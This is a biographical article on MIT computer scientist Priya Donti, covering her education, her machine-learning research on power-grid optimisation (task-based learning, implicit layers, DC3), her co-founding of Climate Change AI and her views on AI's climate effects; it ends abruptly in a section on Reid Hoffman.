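# Priya Donti: education, research and career from Harvey Mudd and Carnegie Mellon to MIT

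## Harvey Mudd College, the Watson year and the power-grid problem

Priya Donti is a computer scientist who applies machine learning, in which computer programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data, to running electric power grids. She is an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a principal investigator at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS). She also co-founded and chairs Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that supports work on machine learning and climate change.

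Donti graduated in 2015 from Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college in Claremont, California, and then spent a year abroad studying power grids on a Thomas J. Watson Fellowship. Her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University spans computer science and public policy, and her thesis is dated 2022. Climate Change AI began in 2019, while she was a doctoral student. After a postdoc at Cornell Tech, she started at MIT in September 2023, according to the university.

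### The power-grid problem

The power entering an electric grid must equal the power leaving it at every moment, both across the whole grid and at each node, or junction. As Donti told Zewe (2026) in *3 Questions*, customers do not register their electricity use ahead of time, so the grid operator, which runs the grid day to day, has to estimate demand. On the supply side, costs and fuel availability change, and the output of solar panels and wind turbines varies with the weather. Some power also turns into heat in the lines, in amounts that depend on how the power flows.

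AI for Climate Action's *Introduction to Power & Energy Systems* (2026), the slides for a class that Donti co-teaches at MIT, uses a tandem bicycle as a rough model of the power grid. The generators are the riders who pedal, and the customers are the load they pull. While the two forces match, the bicycle keeps a constant speed, which stands for the frequency of the grid's alternating current. If they stop matching, the speed changes, but the bicycle's inertia makes the change gradual. On a real grid, that inertia comes from heavy generators spinning in step. Solar panels and batteries do not spin, so a grid that relies on them has less margin for error. Donti concluded in TAE's *How AI can make the U.S. power grid supersmart* that operators will have to manage the grid faster and more precisely, with many more devices attached to it.

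Operators do have levers. They can change how much each power plant produces, charge or discharge batteries, reroute power by switching lines, or shift the hours at which buildings heat and cool themselves. The central calculation is optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's physical limits. In its full form, the unknowns are the power from each controllable generator and the voltage at each node. No generator may exceed its capacity and no line may overheat. In addition, the following equation has to hold at every node k:

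Sₖ = Vₖ × conj(Σₘ Yₖₘ Vₘ)

Here Sₖ is the power generated at node k minus the power consumed there, and the V terms are voltages. The Y terms describe how readily current passes between nodes, so the sum over all nodes m gives the current that flows from node k into the grid. These quantities are complex numbers because an alternating current has a timing as well as a size. "Conj" is the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Conditions like this one are hard constraints, meaning that a solution must satisfy them even if missing them slightly would save a lot of money.

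The equation is difficult because it multiplies voltages by other voltages, which makes it nonlinear, and a change at one node disturbs the flows at its neighbours. "The underlying physics is really nasty," Donti told Pillay (2025) in *Priya Donti*, a TIME magazine profile. Finding the cheapest valid answer for a large grid can take a computer longer than the operator has.

Operators therefore solve an easier problem. A common substitute, DC optimal power flow, fixes the size of every voltage and, in its simplest version, ignores line losses. This makes the equation linear and quick to solve, but the resulting schedule doesn't quite match the real grid. Automatic controls on some generators correct the remaining mismatch in real time. Donti told Zewe that the approximations are often wrong and that renewable energy makes them less accurate. Operators are cautious about any replacement because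 the stakes are high. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview by the research programme that funds some of her work, she noted that breaking the constraints can black out part of a grid, causing deaths and costing billions of dollars.

Machine learning can speed up the choice of generator settings for a power grid. In *How can AI help with climate change?*, Donti explained machine learning to Roberts by contrasting it with older artificial intelligence (AI). A programmer can write down the rules of chess and have a computer reason over them, but nobody can write rules that pick out every photograph of a cat. A machine-learning program instead works out the pattern from many examples. Many current machine-learning programs are neural networks, models made of layers of adjustable numerical operations; deep learning uses networks with many layers. For a power grid, the examples might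 be thousands of past or simulated situations, each with its best generator settings. Training is slow, but the trained network needs only a short run of arithmetic to propose settings for a new situation.

Machine learning struggles with the hard constraints of a power grid. If customers demand 100 megawatts and the lines lose 3, the generators must supply 103. A neural network that proposes 102.9 does well by the usual standard of machine learning, which rewards a small average error, but its answer is invalid. In Masters of Scale's *We have a power grid problem. Can AI fix it?*, Donti put the probability that a model will land on such a constraint at zero, which is right for any condition that demands one exact value out of a continuous range. A reader can usually correct a slightly wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an error of the same size in a grid's settings can cause a large blackout.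 In *Advancing AI for Energy Applications*, Donti (2025) told an audience from the power industry that traditional optimization satisfies the constraints but is slow, while machine learning is fast but struggles with them. In much of her technical research, she tries to get the speed without giving up the constraints.

### Harvey Mudd College

Donti arrived at college intending to work on climate change. Childhood visits to family in India had made her want to do something about inequality, and a high-school biology class had taught her that climate change would make it worse. She expected to study chemistry or materials science and develop better solar panels.

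Donti found that she enjoyed her computer science classes most, but she could not see how the field could help with climate change. She still chose a joint major in computer science and mathematics, with an emphasis in environmental analysis, and kept looking for a way to connect them. She called the decision a "leap of faith" in Climate Change AI's *CCAI Core Team Profile*, a 2023 interview.

For most of her degree, Donti pursued the environmental half of her plan outside the laboratory. She joined, and later co-led, the campus chapter of Engineers for a Sustainable World, a network of student and professional groups. In an interview with the organization, she recalled that the chapter ran a college-wide energy competition and audited the energy use of campus buildings to persuade the administration to set up a $1 million Green Fund. Members also took part in hearings of the California Public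 Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, and Donti helped prepare a speech for a hearing on a proposed new rate structure. She credits the club with showing her that there are technical, social and political routes to change. It also gave her an early look at utility regulation, which few computer science students see.

At Harvey Mudd, Donti did research unrelated to energy with James Boerkoel, a computer science professor whose laboratory studied how people and machines can plan together. In *Exploring Active and Passive Team-Based Coordination* (2014), Donti and Boerkoel distinguished two ways for a machine to cooperate with a person. In active coordination, the machine tries to understand and influence the person's plans, while in passive coordination it only adjusts to what the person does.

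The active project was a smartphone application, the Productivity and Wellness Pal or PaWPal, meant to help students see when they work well. The researchers ran a one-week study at the college in April 2014 to find out what such a tool would need. Phones prompted twenty-five undergraduates at eight random times a day to report what they were doing, how they felt and how absorbed they were. Students tended to be happiest and most effective in the afternoon, and they got more done in academic buildings than in residential ones. They liked learning about themselves from the surveys but disliked being prompted in the middle of a class.

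In *Predicting the Quality of User Experiences to Improve Productivity and Wellness* (2015), Donti, Rosenbloom and colleagues then tried to predict those reports. They used support vector regression, a machine-learning method that fits a function to data while ignoring errors below a chosen size. Its inputs included the hour, the day of the week and whether the student's calendar showed an appointment. They compared it with two simple rules, one that always guessed the most common answer and one that always guessed the average. On the four-point scale the students had used, the model's average error for immersion was 0.63 points, against 0.78 for the better of the two rules. For effectiveness it was 0.57 against 0.67, and for emotional state 0.53 against 0.59.

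The model beat guessing by 10 to 19 percent, a modest gain based on at most 1,400 responses at a single college. The test also pooled all the students, whereas the finished application was supposed to learn each user's habits separately. The group left a trial of the full application for spring 2015.

The passive project is closer to Donti's later work. It dealt with multi-agent scheduling, in which several people or machines have their own tasks and time windows, and a delay for one narrows the options of the others. Earlier researchers had tested their scheduling methods only in simulation. Boerkoel's group wanted to try them on robots and people who had to pass through narrow corridors and hand things to each other on time. The problem of scheduling household appliances that need power at some point before morning looks similar. In 2015, Donti proposed applying multi-agent scheduling to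 the electricity grid and won a National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, according to Harvey Mudd College's *NSF Graduate Fellowships Announced* (2015).

 

Donti later told Climate Change AI that her two interests first came together when she found a paper arguing that AI would be a critical component of grids with large amounts of renewable energy. An MIT interview adds that the researchers worked in the United Kingdom. Neither interview names the paper. It may be *Delivering the smart grid* (Rogers, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2012), written at the University of Southampton, though this is a guess. *Delivering the smart grid* called AI essential to the smart grid, a grid that uses communication and automated control to match supply and demand, and singled out multi-agent systems, the field in which Boerkoel worked. In 2015 Donti gave the college a somewhat different history,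 in which the research with Boerkoel led her to smart grids. The two versions are compatible, since a student already working on multi-agent scheduling would have had good reason to read such a paper.

### The Watson year

The Thomas J. Watson Fellowship pays new graduates to spend a year outside the United States on a project of their own design. Fifty of about 700 candidates won it in 2015, and each received $30,000, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Two Seniors Earn Watson Fellowships*. Fellows may not return home during the year. They do not have to submit a thesis or other product at the end, The American Bazaar reported.

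Donti called her project "Smart Grids: Policies, People, and a New Pulse". She suspected that the purpose of smart grids, and how well they worked, might depend on a country's government and culture, even as environmentalists hailed them as the way to use more renewable energy. She proposed to visit countries at different stages of smart-grid policy to learn why policymakers wanted the grids, how they planned them, and how the grids affected local people. She credited political scientist Paul Steinberg's course in comparative environmental politics with showing her why local politics matters to social change.

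The plan listed Germany, India, South Korea and Chile. Japan was added later, and Podknife's *Priya Donti* (2023), a set of podcast episode notes, lists all five. In each country, Donti interviewed people about what they meant by "smart grids" or "next-generation power grids", and about the technical, policy and social considerations behind modernising a grid. She wanted to learn how people in different places saw the purpose of their grid. An engineer who starts from the optimal power flow equation can take that purpose for granted, as finding the cheapest schedule that respects the limits.

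Donti has said that the year gave her "a lot of perspective" for the doctorate, but it is hard to be more specific. *Publications*, her own list, has nothing between a student abstract in 2015 and a machine-learning paper in 2017, so the interviews left no research paper that could be used to check her recollection. The year did not decide where she went next, because she had already chosen Carnegie Mellon for her graduate research by April 2015, before she left.

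## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon

Donti earned a joint PhD from Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department and Department of Engineering and Public Policy. Her co-advisors were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher in computer science, and Inês Azevedo, who studies energy systems and the pollution they cause. On the computer science side, Donti developed methods for building a grid's physics into neural networks, and on the policy side, she studied how much a change to the grid helps the climate and people's health. The two sides overlapped, since Kolter also worked on the main emissions study and Azevedo on one of the machine-learning papers.

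Donti's 2015 NSF Graduate Research Fellowship helped pay for the work, as did the Department of Energy Computational Science Graduate Fellowship she won in 2017, according to her Siebel Scholars profile. Near the end of her doctorate, she received a Siebel Scholarship, which is for graduate students in business, computer science, bioengineering and energy science. Carnegie Mellon University's *Donti named a 2022 Siebel Scholar* (2021) announced the award in October 2021. A few months earlier, MIT Technology Review put her on its 2021 list of 35 innovators under 35 for her research and Climate Change AI, as the Krell Institute reported in *Magazine Names Fellow as One of 35 Leading Innovators Under 35* (2021).

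Her thesis, "Bridging Deep Learning and Electric Power Systems", won the 2022 Doctoral Dissertation Award of SIGEnergy, the energy group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Carnegie Mellon University's *Donti recieves SIGEnergy Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2023) reported the award that February.

### Emissions in the PJM region

A city that wants to cut pollution from electricity can buy wind power or subsidise efficient appliances. To compare these options, it needs to estimate how much pollution each megawatt-hour avoids. The traditional estimate uses average emissions intensity, which is a year's pollution from all the power plants in a region divided by the electricity they generate.

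However, when a new wind farm supplies power, operators turn down particular plants and leave the rest alone. Marginal emissions intensity covers only the plants that respond, and it varies with the hour and the place. Suppose half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants, which emit no carbon dioxide as they run, and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The average is 0.2 tonnes. If only the gas plants respond to the wind farm, each megawatt-hour of wind avoids 0.4 tonnes, twice the average.

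In *How Much Are We Saving after All?* (2019), Donti, Kolter and Azevedo measured the difference for PJM, the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States, which supplies about a fifth of the country's power. For some interventions, average intensities understated the avoided damage to health, the environment and the climate by almost 50 percent, according to Stanford University's *Are we underestimating the benefits of investing in renewable energy?* Intensities only one year out of date overstated the avoided damage by 25 to 35 percent, presumably because the grid had since become cleaner. Donti pointed out that such data are often published after a long delay.

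Marginal intensities describe how existing plants respond to a small change, so they are a weaker guide to a programme large enough to close plants or lead to new ones. Azevedo told Stanford University that Boston University had used some of the group's earlier marginal estimates to decide where to buy renewable energy. Donti helps maintain a public tool that publishes these figures for the whole United States, according to her web page *Miscellaneous*.

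### Implicit layers

The thesis's central idea is to put the grid's equations inside the neural network. In *Bridging Deep Learning and Electric Power Systems*, a talk with the same title as the thesis, Donti (2021) presented implicit layers as the general tool for doing this.

An ordinary, or explicit, layer uses a formula to turn its input into its output. For an input x, an implicit layer instead outputs a value z that satisfies a condition, g(z, x) = 0. Power flow fits this description well because, once an engineer fixes the power entering and leaving each node, the voltages must satisfy the grid's equations, but no formula gives them directly. A computer starts from a guess and improves it until the equations hold.

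Training is harder. A neural network learns by tracing its final error backwards through the layers, which requires knowing how much each layer's output would change if its input changed slightly. For an implicit layer, the implicit function theorem from calculus gives the answer. When x changes, z has to change by just enough to keep g at zero:

∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂z)(dz/dx) = 0, so dz/dx = −(∂g/∂x) / (∂g/∂z)

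Suppose one generator supplies a town over a line that loses 0.0005z² megawatts when the generator produces z. If the town's demand is x, then z − 0.0005z² − x = 0. To meet a demand of 95 megawatts, the generator has to produce 100, because the line loses 5. The theorem gives dz/dx = 1/(1 − 0.001z), or about 1.11, so one more megawatt of demand takes about 1.11 more megawatts of generation. The computer gets this number from the solution it already has, without solving the equation again. A real grid has many unknowns, so the computer has to solve a system of linear equations instead of doing a single division.

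An implicit layer can also solve an optimization problem, because the best solution to a suitable problem satisfies a known set of equations, to which the theorem applies. In 2017, Brandon Amos and Kolter published OptNet, a layer that solves one common class of optimization problems. Donti did not invent such layers, but she spent much of her doctoral work finding uses for implicit layers in power systems and making them practical there.

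One use, in 2018, was to run optimal power flow in reverse. Donti, Azevedo and Kolter wanted to know whether someone with data on a grid's generation and prices could work out the generators' costs and the properties of the network. Their program guessed the hidden values, solved optimal power flow with them, compared the results with the data and adjusted the guesses. Donti reported in her lecture slides, *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, that the program could recover some of the values. The question matters for policy as well as engineering because published grid data may reveal more than the publisher intended.

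Donti also used implicit layers for control. In a 2021 paper with Kolter and others, a neural network suggests an action, and a final layer moves it to the nearest action that keeps the system stable under the worst disturbance in an assumed range. Even an untrained network gets this guarantee, because it comes from the final layer. The guarantee depends on real disturbances staying within the assumed range, and Donti listed slow computation as a drawback. A related method controlled the heating in a simulation of a Carnegie Mellon building. It used 33,271 kilowatt-hours, 24 percent less than the existing controller's 43,709, with similar predicted comfort. The best earlier learning method in the comparison used 34,678, so it had already achieved most of that saving.

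### Task-based learning

Models that forecast electricity demand normally learn to minimize average error, and operators then use the forecasts to schedule generators. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) instead trained a model to minimize the penalties for shortages and excess generation that resulted from its forecasts. Their neural network predicted demand for each of the next 24 hours. An implicit layer then chose the generation schedule with the lowest expected penalty, subject to a limit on how much output could change from hour to hour. The penalty per unit was 100 times higher for a shortage than for an excess. During training, the computer calculated the penalty from actual demand and traced it back through the schedule to the forecast.

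The researchers trained the task-based network on seven years of real grid data and tested it on the following 1.75 years. Its penalties were 38.6 percent lower than those of a network trained for accuracy, even though the latter predicted demand better. The advantage shrank to 8.6 percent against a simpler method that trained for accuracy but gave more weight to examples with high penalties, although that method's results varied widely between runs.

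The worse forecast led to a better schedule because training on the penalties shifted the forecasts to make up for a false assumption. Both networks treated actual demand as scattering around the forecast in a bell curve of constant width, which Donti and colleagues knew to be false but which makes the calculation manageable. Training on the penalties would not improve a forecaster that already got all the probabilities right. The penalties were only stand-ins for an operator's real costs, so the 38.6 percent figure is not a saving on electricity bills. In a second test, on scheduling a battery, the average improvement was not statistically significant.

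### DC3

Task-based learning improves the forecast but still needs an optimization solver to make the schedule. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, tried to replace the solver. DC3 stands for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction, and it approximates problems of this form:

minimise f(y) subject to h(y) = 0 and g(y) ≤ 0

In optimal power flow, f is the cost of generation and y contains the generator outputs and voltages. The equalities h are the power flow equations, and the inequalities g are limits on equipment and voltages.

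DC3 begins with a neural network that takes the demand at each node and predicts some of the unknowns. If there are 100 unknowns and 60 equalities, the network predicts 40, because the equalities determine the rest. For a power grid, it predicts the voltage level at each node with a generator and the power from every generator except those at a reference node, which takes up the remaining imbalance. The last layer keeps each predicted value between its minimum and maximum.

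The next step, completion, solves the equalities for the remaining unknowns. DC3 finds the missing voltages with Newton's method, a standard way to solve nonlinear equations by repeatedly improving an estimate. It then calculates the other generator values from a formula. Completion is an implicit layer, so training can take it into account.

The completed solution may still break a limit, for instance by requiring more power than the reference generator can produce. The correction step adds up the squares of all the violations and changes the predicted values in the direction that reduces this sum fastest. The other unknowns change with them to preserve the equalities. DC3 repeats the correction a fixed number of times, five in the power-grid test.

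Suppose that two generators must supply 100 megawatts, with no line losses, and the second can produce at most 60. The network outputs 30 for the first, so completion sets the second to 70, which is 10 over its limit. If p is the output of the first generator, the violation is 40 − p, and the slope of its square is −2(40 − p), or −20 at p = 30. A gradient step of size 0.25 raises p by 5, giving 35 and 65. The slope is now −10, so the next step gives 37.5 and 62.5. The total stays at 100, but each step only halves the violation. After five steps the second generator is still about 0.3 megawatts over its limit, and no finite number of steps removes the violation completely. A step size of 0.5 would reach the limit exactly in one step here, but there is no such easy choice for a grid with many limits that interact.

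DC3 accounts for the problem's objective during training, not in the correction step. The network learns to minimise the objective value of the final solution plus a penalty for any remaining violations, so it does not need solved examples, which can take a lot of computation to produce.

Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a standard 57-node model grid. They generated 1,200 patterns of demand and used 1,000 for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. They ran the experiment five times and compared DC3 with PYPOWER, a conventional solver, and with simpler neural networks. The table gives averages in the paper's units. The violation columns are based on the largest violation in each test case.

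| Method | Cost | Equality violation | Limit violation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYPOWER | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.949 |
| DC3 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.089 |
| Network trained with penalties only | 3.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Network with completion, trained on solved examples | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.039 |

Solutions from the network trained only with penalties look cheaper than the solver's because they fail to balance the grid. DC3 had the same problem to a much smaller degree. On 97 of the 100 test cases, its solutions cost on average 0.22 percent more than PYPOWER's. On the other three, they cost 0.30, 1.85 and 5.51 percent less, which the researchers attributed to slight constraint violations. The zeros in DC3's row are therefore rounded averages and do not mean that every solution was valid.

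The completion step mattered more than the correction step in this test. Removing correction raised the average limit violation only to 0.01, while removing completion raised the equality violation to 0.14. The researchers suggested that the limits on this grid may have been easier to satisfy than the equalities.

The tenfold gain in speed depended on running DC3 on a graphics processor, where it solved all 100 cases together in 0.089 seconds. On an ordinary processor it took 0.906 seconds, only slightly less than PYPOWER's figure. The researchers calculated that figure by dividing PYPOWER's total time by 100, as if each case had a processor to itself, which favours PYPOWER if an operator wants to study many situations at once. DC3 did less well on a simpler class of problems with linear constraints, where its solutions were on average 10.59 percent worse than the best ones and a specialised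 solver was about nine times as fast.

DC3 does not guarantee a valid schedule for a power grid. The correction is guaranteed to converge only when the constraints are linear, and even then only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Because the power flow equations are nonlinear, each correction step only approximates the matching change in the other unknowns, and can slightly upset the balance that completion achieved. DC3 also gives no guarantee on cost. The test problem left out the limits on power flowing through each line, which a real operator has to respect, and it varied only the demand, so DC3 was not tested with a line or generator out of service.

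### Later research on DC3 and implicit layers

Researchers have since kept the idea of predicting some values and solving for the rest, but have looked for better ways to handle the limits. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) objected that implicit layers in general take too much computation, since they may require solving a system of equations for every example, both in training and in use. He favoured repair layers designed for a specific problem.

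His repair layer for balancing supply and demand moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its maximum. For example, say a network assigns 30 and 50 megawatts to two generators with maximums of 80 and 60, and demand is 100. Supply is 20 megawatts short and the generators have 60 to spare, so each moves a third of the way to its maximum, to about 46.7 and 53.3. This single calculation meets demand exactly and keeps both generators within their limits, whereas DC3's correction only approaches a limit. The formula works because this problem has a single, linear balance equation, so it doesn't carry over directly to the full power flow equations, the harder problem that DC3 addressed.

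Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UNION*, worked with the full equations at a much larger scale. They cited DC3 among the earlier methods that build in the constraints, and their system has a similar structure. A neural network predicts the generator settings, and an implicit layer solves for the rest of the grid. They trained one network for seven grids, the largest with 4,601 nodes, and included a model of South Korea's transmission grid. They also enforced the line limits missing from the DC3 test and tried the network on line and generator outages that were not in its training data.

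Before any repair, their solutions satisfied 99.73 percent of the individual constraints on average, but only 27.24 percent of the solutions satisfied all of them. On four of the larger grids, none did. A large grid has thousands of constraints, so even if each is rarely violated, almost every solution will violate at least one.

Park and colleagues therefore added a separate restoration step, which adjusts the generators by fixed rules, solves the power flow equations again and accepts a change only if it reduces the violations enough. This raised the share of fully valid solutions to 99.56 percent, and their cost differed from the conventional solver's by 1.23 percent on average. On the three largest grids, the whole calculation took a little over a tenth of a second per case. Park and colleagues did not run DC3 on these grids, but their results make its test on 57 nodes look like an early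 demonstration. Even with restoration, about 3 percent of the solutions on one 2,312-node grid remained invalid, all because of overloads on a few lines that adjusting the generators could do little to relieve.

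## Climate Change AI and Donti's public views on AI and climate

Donti's doctoral research dealt with electricity, but in 2019 she also co-wrote a survey of where machine learning could help with climate change in general. The survey drew so much interest that she and two of her co-authors founded Climate Change AI.

### The 2019 survey

David Rolnick, a machine-learning researcher who later worked with Donti on DC3, came up with the idea for the survey. He wanted to move into climate work and needed to find out how he could be useful. Donti told Masters of Scale in March 2026 that Rolnick decided he might as well share what he learned, and gathered a group to write it up.

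*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) covers 13 areas, including electricity, transport, farming, climate prediction and finance. Of Rolnick's 21 co-authors, 12 wrote sections and nine gave expert advice, among them Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Rolnick edited the paper with Donti, Lynn Kaack and Kelly Kochanski, and Donti wrote the electricity section alone.

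In a 2023 interview with Climate Change AI, Donti said that the group had treated the usefulness of machine learning as a hypothesis. They read the literature, talked to people in each field and left out applications where they thought AI was irrelevant. Because they selected the uses this way, the length of the list doesn't indicate how much of the climate problem machine learning could solve. Rolnick and colleagues wrote that machine learning was no "silver bullet" and that society had failed to adopt many useful technologies it already had.

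They also labeled some of the uses. "High Leverage" marked bottlenecks that seemed especially well suited to machine learning, "Long-term" marked uses that would matter mainly after 2040, and "Uncertain Impact" marked uses that might have harmful side effects or even raise emissions.

Donti labeled the forecasting of electricity supply and demand "High Leverage." Wind and solar output can fall short of a forecast, so grid operators keep other sources ready, often coal and gas plants that emit carbon dioxide even on standby. If wind farms are forecast to produce 1,000 megawatts but might produce only 800, the operator needs 200 megawatts on standby. If a better forecast narrows the possible shortfall to 100 megawatts, the operator needs only half as much.

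Donti had used task-based learning to train demand forecasts for cheaper schedules, and she also proposed that a similar program could train them to minimise greenhouse gas emissions. She warned that equipment that seems clean does not always cut emissions. Batteries, for example, can increase them on a grid with many fossil-fuel plants, depending on when they charge and discharge.

### From a workshop to a nonprofit

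Donti and her co-authors ran a workshop alongside the paper. She recalled that hundreds of people came, with lines out the door, and that many wanted to know how to find collaborators and funding. She told MIT Technology Review that the response to the paper had shown how many people felt a moral obligation to work on climate change but lacked a community to do it in.

Donti, Kaack and Rolnick founded Climate Change AI in June 2019 to provide that community. It started as a volunteer initiative and became a US nonprofit on 14 June 2021, according to Climate Change AI. The Innovators Under 35 award that Donti won later that month recognised the survey, her grid research and Climate Change AI. MIT Technology Review, which receives more than 500 nominations a year, placed her among its "Visionaries", according to Harvey Mudd College's *Alumna Priya Donti Named an MIT Technology Review 2021 Innovator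 Under 35*.

The three founders shared the role of chair. By March 2023 Donti was also executive director, funded by the Runway Startup Postdoc Program at Cornell Tech. The program paid her to build an organization, whereas postdocs normally fund research. Volunteers still did most of the work at Climate Change AI, and Donti was looking for money to hire staff. She remained a chair after she moved to MIT, and Maria João Sousa was executive director by April 2026.

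The workshops have continued, including one at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Climate Change AI held its first summer school in August 2022 and its fourth virtual one from 20 July to 22 August 2026. Participants in 2026 paid $30, or $10 if they lived outside a high-income country, and could ask for a waiver. Donti helped organise the 2026 school and gave the opening lecture with Rolnick and Sousa. Students worked through exercises such as detecting deforestation in satellite images or using machine learning for optimal power flow. Climate Change AI had told applicants that the course would not focus on commercial assistants such as ChatGPT.

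The organization also funds research. In August 2021, Climate Change AI (2021) announced a first round of $1.8 million, with up to $150,000 per project. It funded 13 of almost 200 applications, although its reviewers had rated 50 outstanding, according to Climate Change AI (2022). Climate Change AI (2024) announced a later round that funded nine more projects. In April 2026, Climate Change AI (2026) awarded $1.7 million to 12 projects out of more than 400 applications from 78 countries. The success rate had fallen from about 7 percent in the first round to about 3 percent.

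Over the three rounds, Climate Change AI allocated $4.9 million to 34 projects. One of the 2026 projects is close to Donti's research on marginal emissions. Its team, from the University of Alberta, the University of California San Diego and the grid operator ISO New England, plans to model how emission rates vary across a grid. As of November 2026, Climate Change AI had no further rounds planned despite rising demand, and was inviting partners to support the programme.

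Grant winners must produce a public dataset, because missing data holds up much of this research. Climate Change AI's *Data Gaps (Beta)*, a catalogue compiled with support from Google DeepMind, sorts the problems into six categories. One, "Wish", covers data that does not exist yet. Four others cover data that is hard to obtain, hard to use, unreliable or insufficient, and the last covers everything else. Donti gave Masters of Scale the example of microphones that record wildlife in remote places. The recordings can help researchers track biodiversity, but the nonprofits that collect them do not always have enough storage to share them.

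### Advice to governments

Donti's policy work addressed the harm AI can do to the climate as well as its uses. She was one of four lead authors of a 2021 report for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum where governments and experts discuss the development of AI. The others were Rolnick, Kaack and Peter Clutton-Brock of the Centre for AI & Climate. Climate Change AI announced the report in *Climate Change and AI* (2021) on 8 November, the day it was presented at COP26, that year's United Nations climate conference.

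*Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021) made 48 recommendations, 19 of them on supporting useful applications. It recommended that governments set up task forces on data in industries that matter for the climate, put AI experts on their climate policy teams, and maintain public-interest tools that no company would find profitable. It also recommended that they choose research projects for their likely effect on the climate, whether or not the technology is exciting.

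Only four recommendations were listed under reducing AI's negative effects, but they were among the most concrete. Under them, governments would not directly fund uses of AI that work against climate goals, would include cloud computing in carbon pricing, and would buy AI services only from companies with a net-zero target that covers their supply chains. The remaining 25 dealt with training, international cooperation and measurement, and included a proposal to require, where appropriate, reports on the emissions from developing and using AI. The recommendations were personal opinions and did not commit GPAI or its member governments to anything.

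In 2022, Donti, Kaack, Rolnick and three others published a paper in *Nature Climate Change* on measuring how machine learning affects emissions. They divided the effects into three categories, which Donti still used in a 2024 talk.

The first category is computing, which includes the electricity that models use and the emissions from making the hardware. In 2020, all information and communications technology caused about 1.4 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Large cloud data centres accounted for 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and the researchers thought it likely that machine learning made up less than a quarter of the data centres' workload. By these estimates, machine learning in those data centres caused no more than about 0.05 percent of global emissions. That was before the boom in generative AI, which produces text and images.

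The second category is the immediate effect of an application. A program that runs a building's heating more efficiently cuts emissions, while one that helps a company find and extract oil more cheaply can increase them. The researchers could not say which kind had the larger total effect, because nobody had good data on how widely people were using either.

System-level effects, the third category, arise when an application changes how people behave or which technologies they adopt. Suppose self-driving cars use 20 percent less fuel per kilometre, but people travel 30 percent farther because they can work or sleep on the way. Total fuel use then rises by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), but a study that measured only fuel per kilometre would show a 20 percent saving. Cheap self-driving cars could also draw money and road space away from trains and buses, and this would be hard to undo.

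Computing is the easiest of the three to measure, and system-level effects are the hardest. Donti and her co-authors argued that the largest effects were probably not the easiest to measure. A debate about data centres' electricity use can therefore miss much of AI's effect on the climate, good or bad. Their remedies included a carbon price, which would discourage emissions from all three sources without anyone having to trace them to particular programs.

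### Donti's views in 2025 and 2026

Few people mentioned AI and climate change together when Donti helped found Climate Change AI. By 2026 people mentioned them together very often, and Donti had begun using much of her public comment to correct what she saw as misconceptions. In September 2025, when TIME named her to its list of influential people in AI, she told Climate Change AI (2025) that AI could be an asset for climate and energy only if "actual climate needs and planetary limits" guided its development.

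In March 2026, Donti described AI to Masters of Scale as having a support role. A solar power forecast, for instance, cuts emissions only if an operator uses it to make a different decision, so a project also has to consider who that operator is and how they decide. In her own field, Donti said she could not think how anyone would optimise next-generation power grids without AI, but she still regarded it as one part of a larger system.

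She also objected to treating AI as a single technology. Many newcomers to Climate Change AI's programmes, she said, assume that "AI for climate" means large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In January 2026, she told Zewe that a smaller model trained on less data uses far less energy than a large general-purpose one. Her own grid models can be smaller partly because she builds in the physics, which they would otherwise have to learn from data. She would start with a model for one task and extend it to related tasks on the same grid, rather than with a model meant to do everything.

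Donti relies on this distinction when she answers a question she hears often, whether AI's benefits to the electricity sector will make up for the electricity it uses. She replied that the benefits and the electricity use usually come from different kinds of AI. For example, if a small forecasting program saved a grid 1,000 megawatt-hours a year and a data centre for chatbots used 800, the net saving would be 200. But the grid could use the forecasting program without the data centre, and would then save 1,000, minus the small amount the program itself uses.

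Donti therefore thinks that current investment in AI does not match the benefits people want from it. She told Zewe that the fastest-growing technologies use enormous resources but do not provide the "lion's share" of the possible benefits in energy, though she added that they were not useless. Her organization's 2026 summer school included an exercise that used a large language model to help forecast dengue fever outbreaks. Donti gave no figures for how the benefits divide between large and small models, so her claim rests on her knowledge of the field.

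Donti told Masters of Scale that whatever growth in data centres society chooses to accommodate should run on clean power, and that builders should avoid places short of water. She did not call for an end to new data centres, but she asked whether they should get new renewable energy first when other users need it. Plans for cutting global emissions depend on using energy efficiently as well as producing it cleanly.

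Donti's idea of democratization follows from her view that different problems need different kinds of AI. She uses the word to mean that more people have the skills and resources to shape AI themselves, whereas technology companies often use it to mean that more people can use their products. She argued that an energy system in India needs different tools from one in the United States, and people who only buy finished products have little chance to adapt them. Climate Change AI tries to put this idea into practice through cheap courses and public datasets, though Google DeepMind, a leading developer of large models, helped pay for its data catalogue and its second and third rounds of grants.

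### Reid Hoffman's case

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and Inflection AI, is much more optimistic than Donti. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed both of them for the same podcast, said he believed AI could be a "platinum bullet" for climate change. Hoffman did not use the phrase himself in *Reid Hoffman on AI’s environmental impact and the path to sustainability*, which Masters of Scale re-released in May 2025, but he accepted it and argued for the idea behind it.

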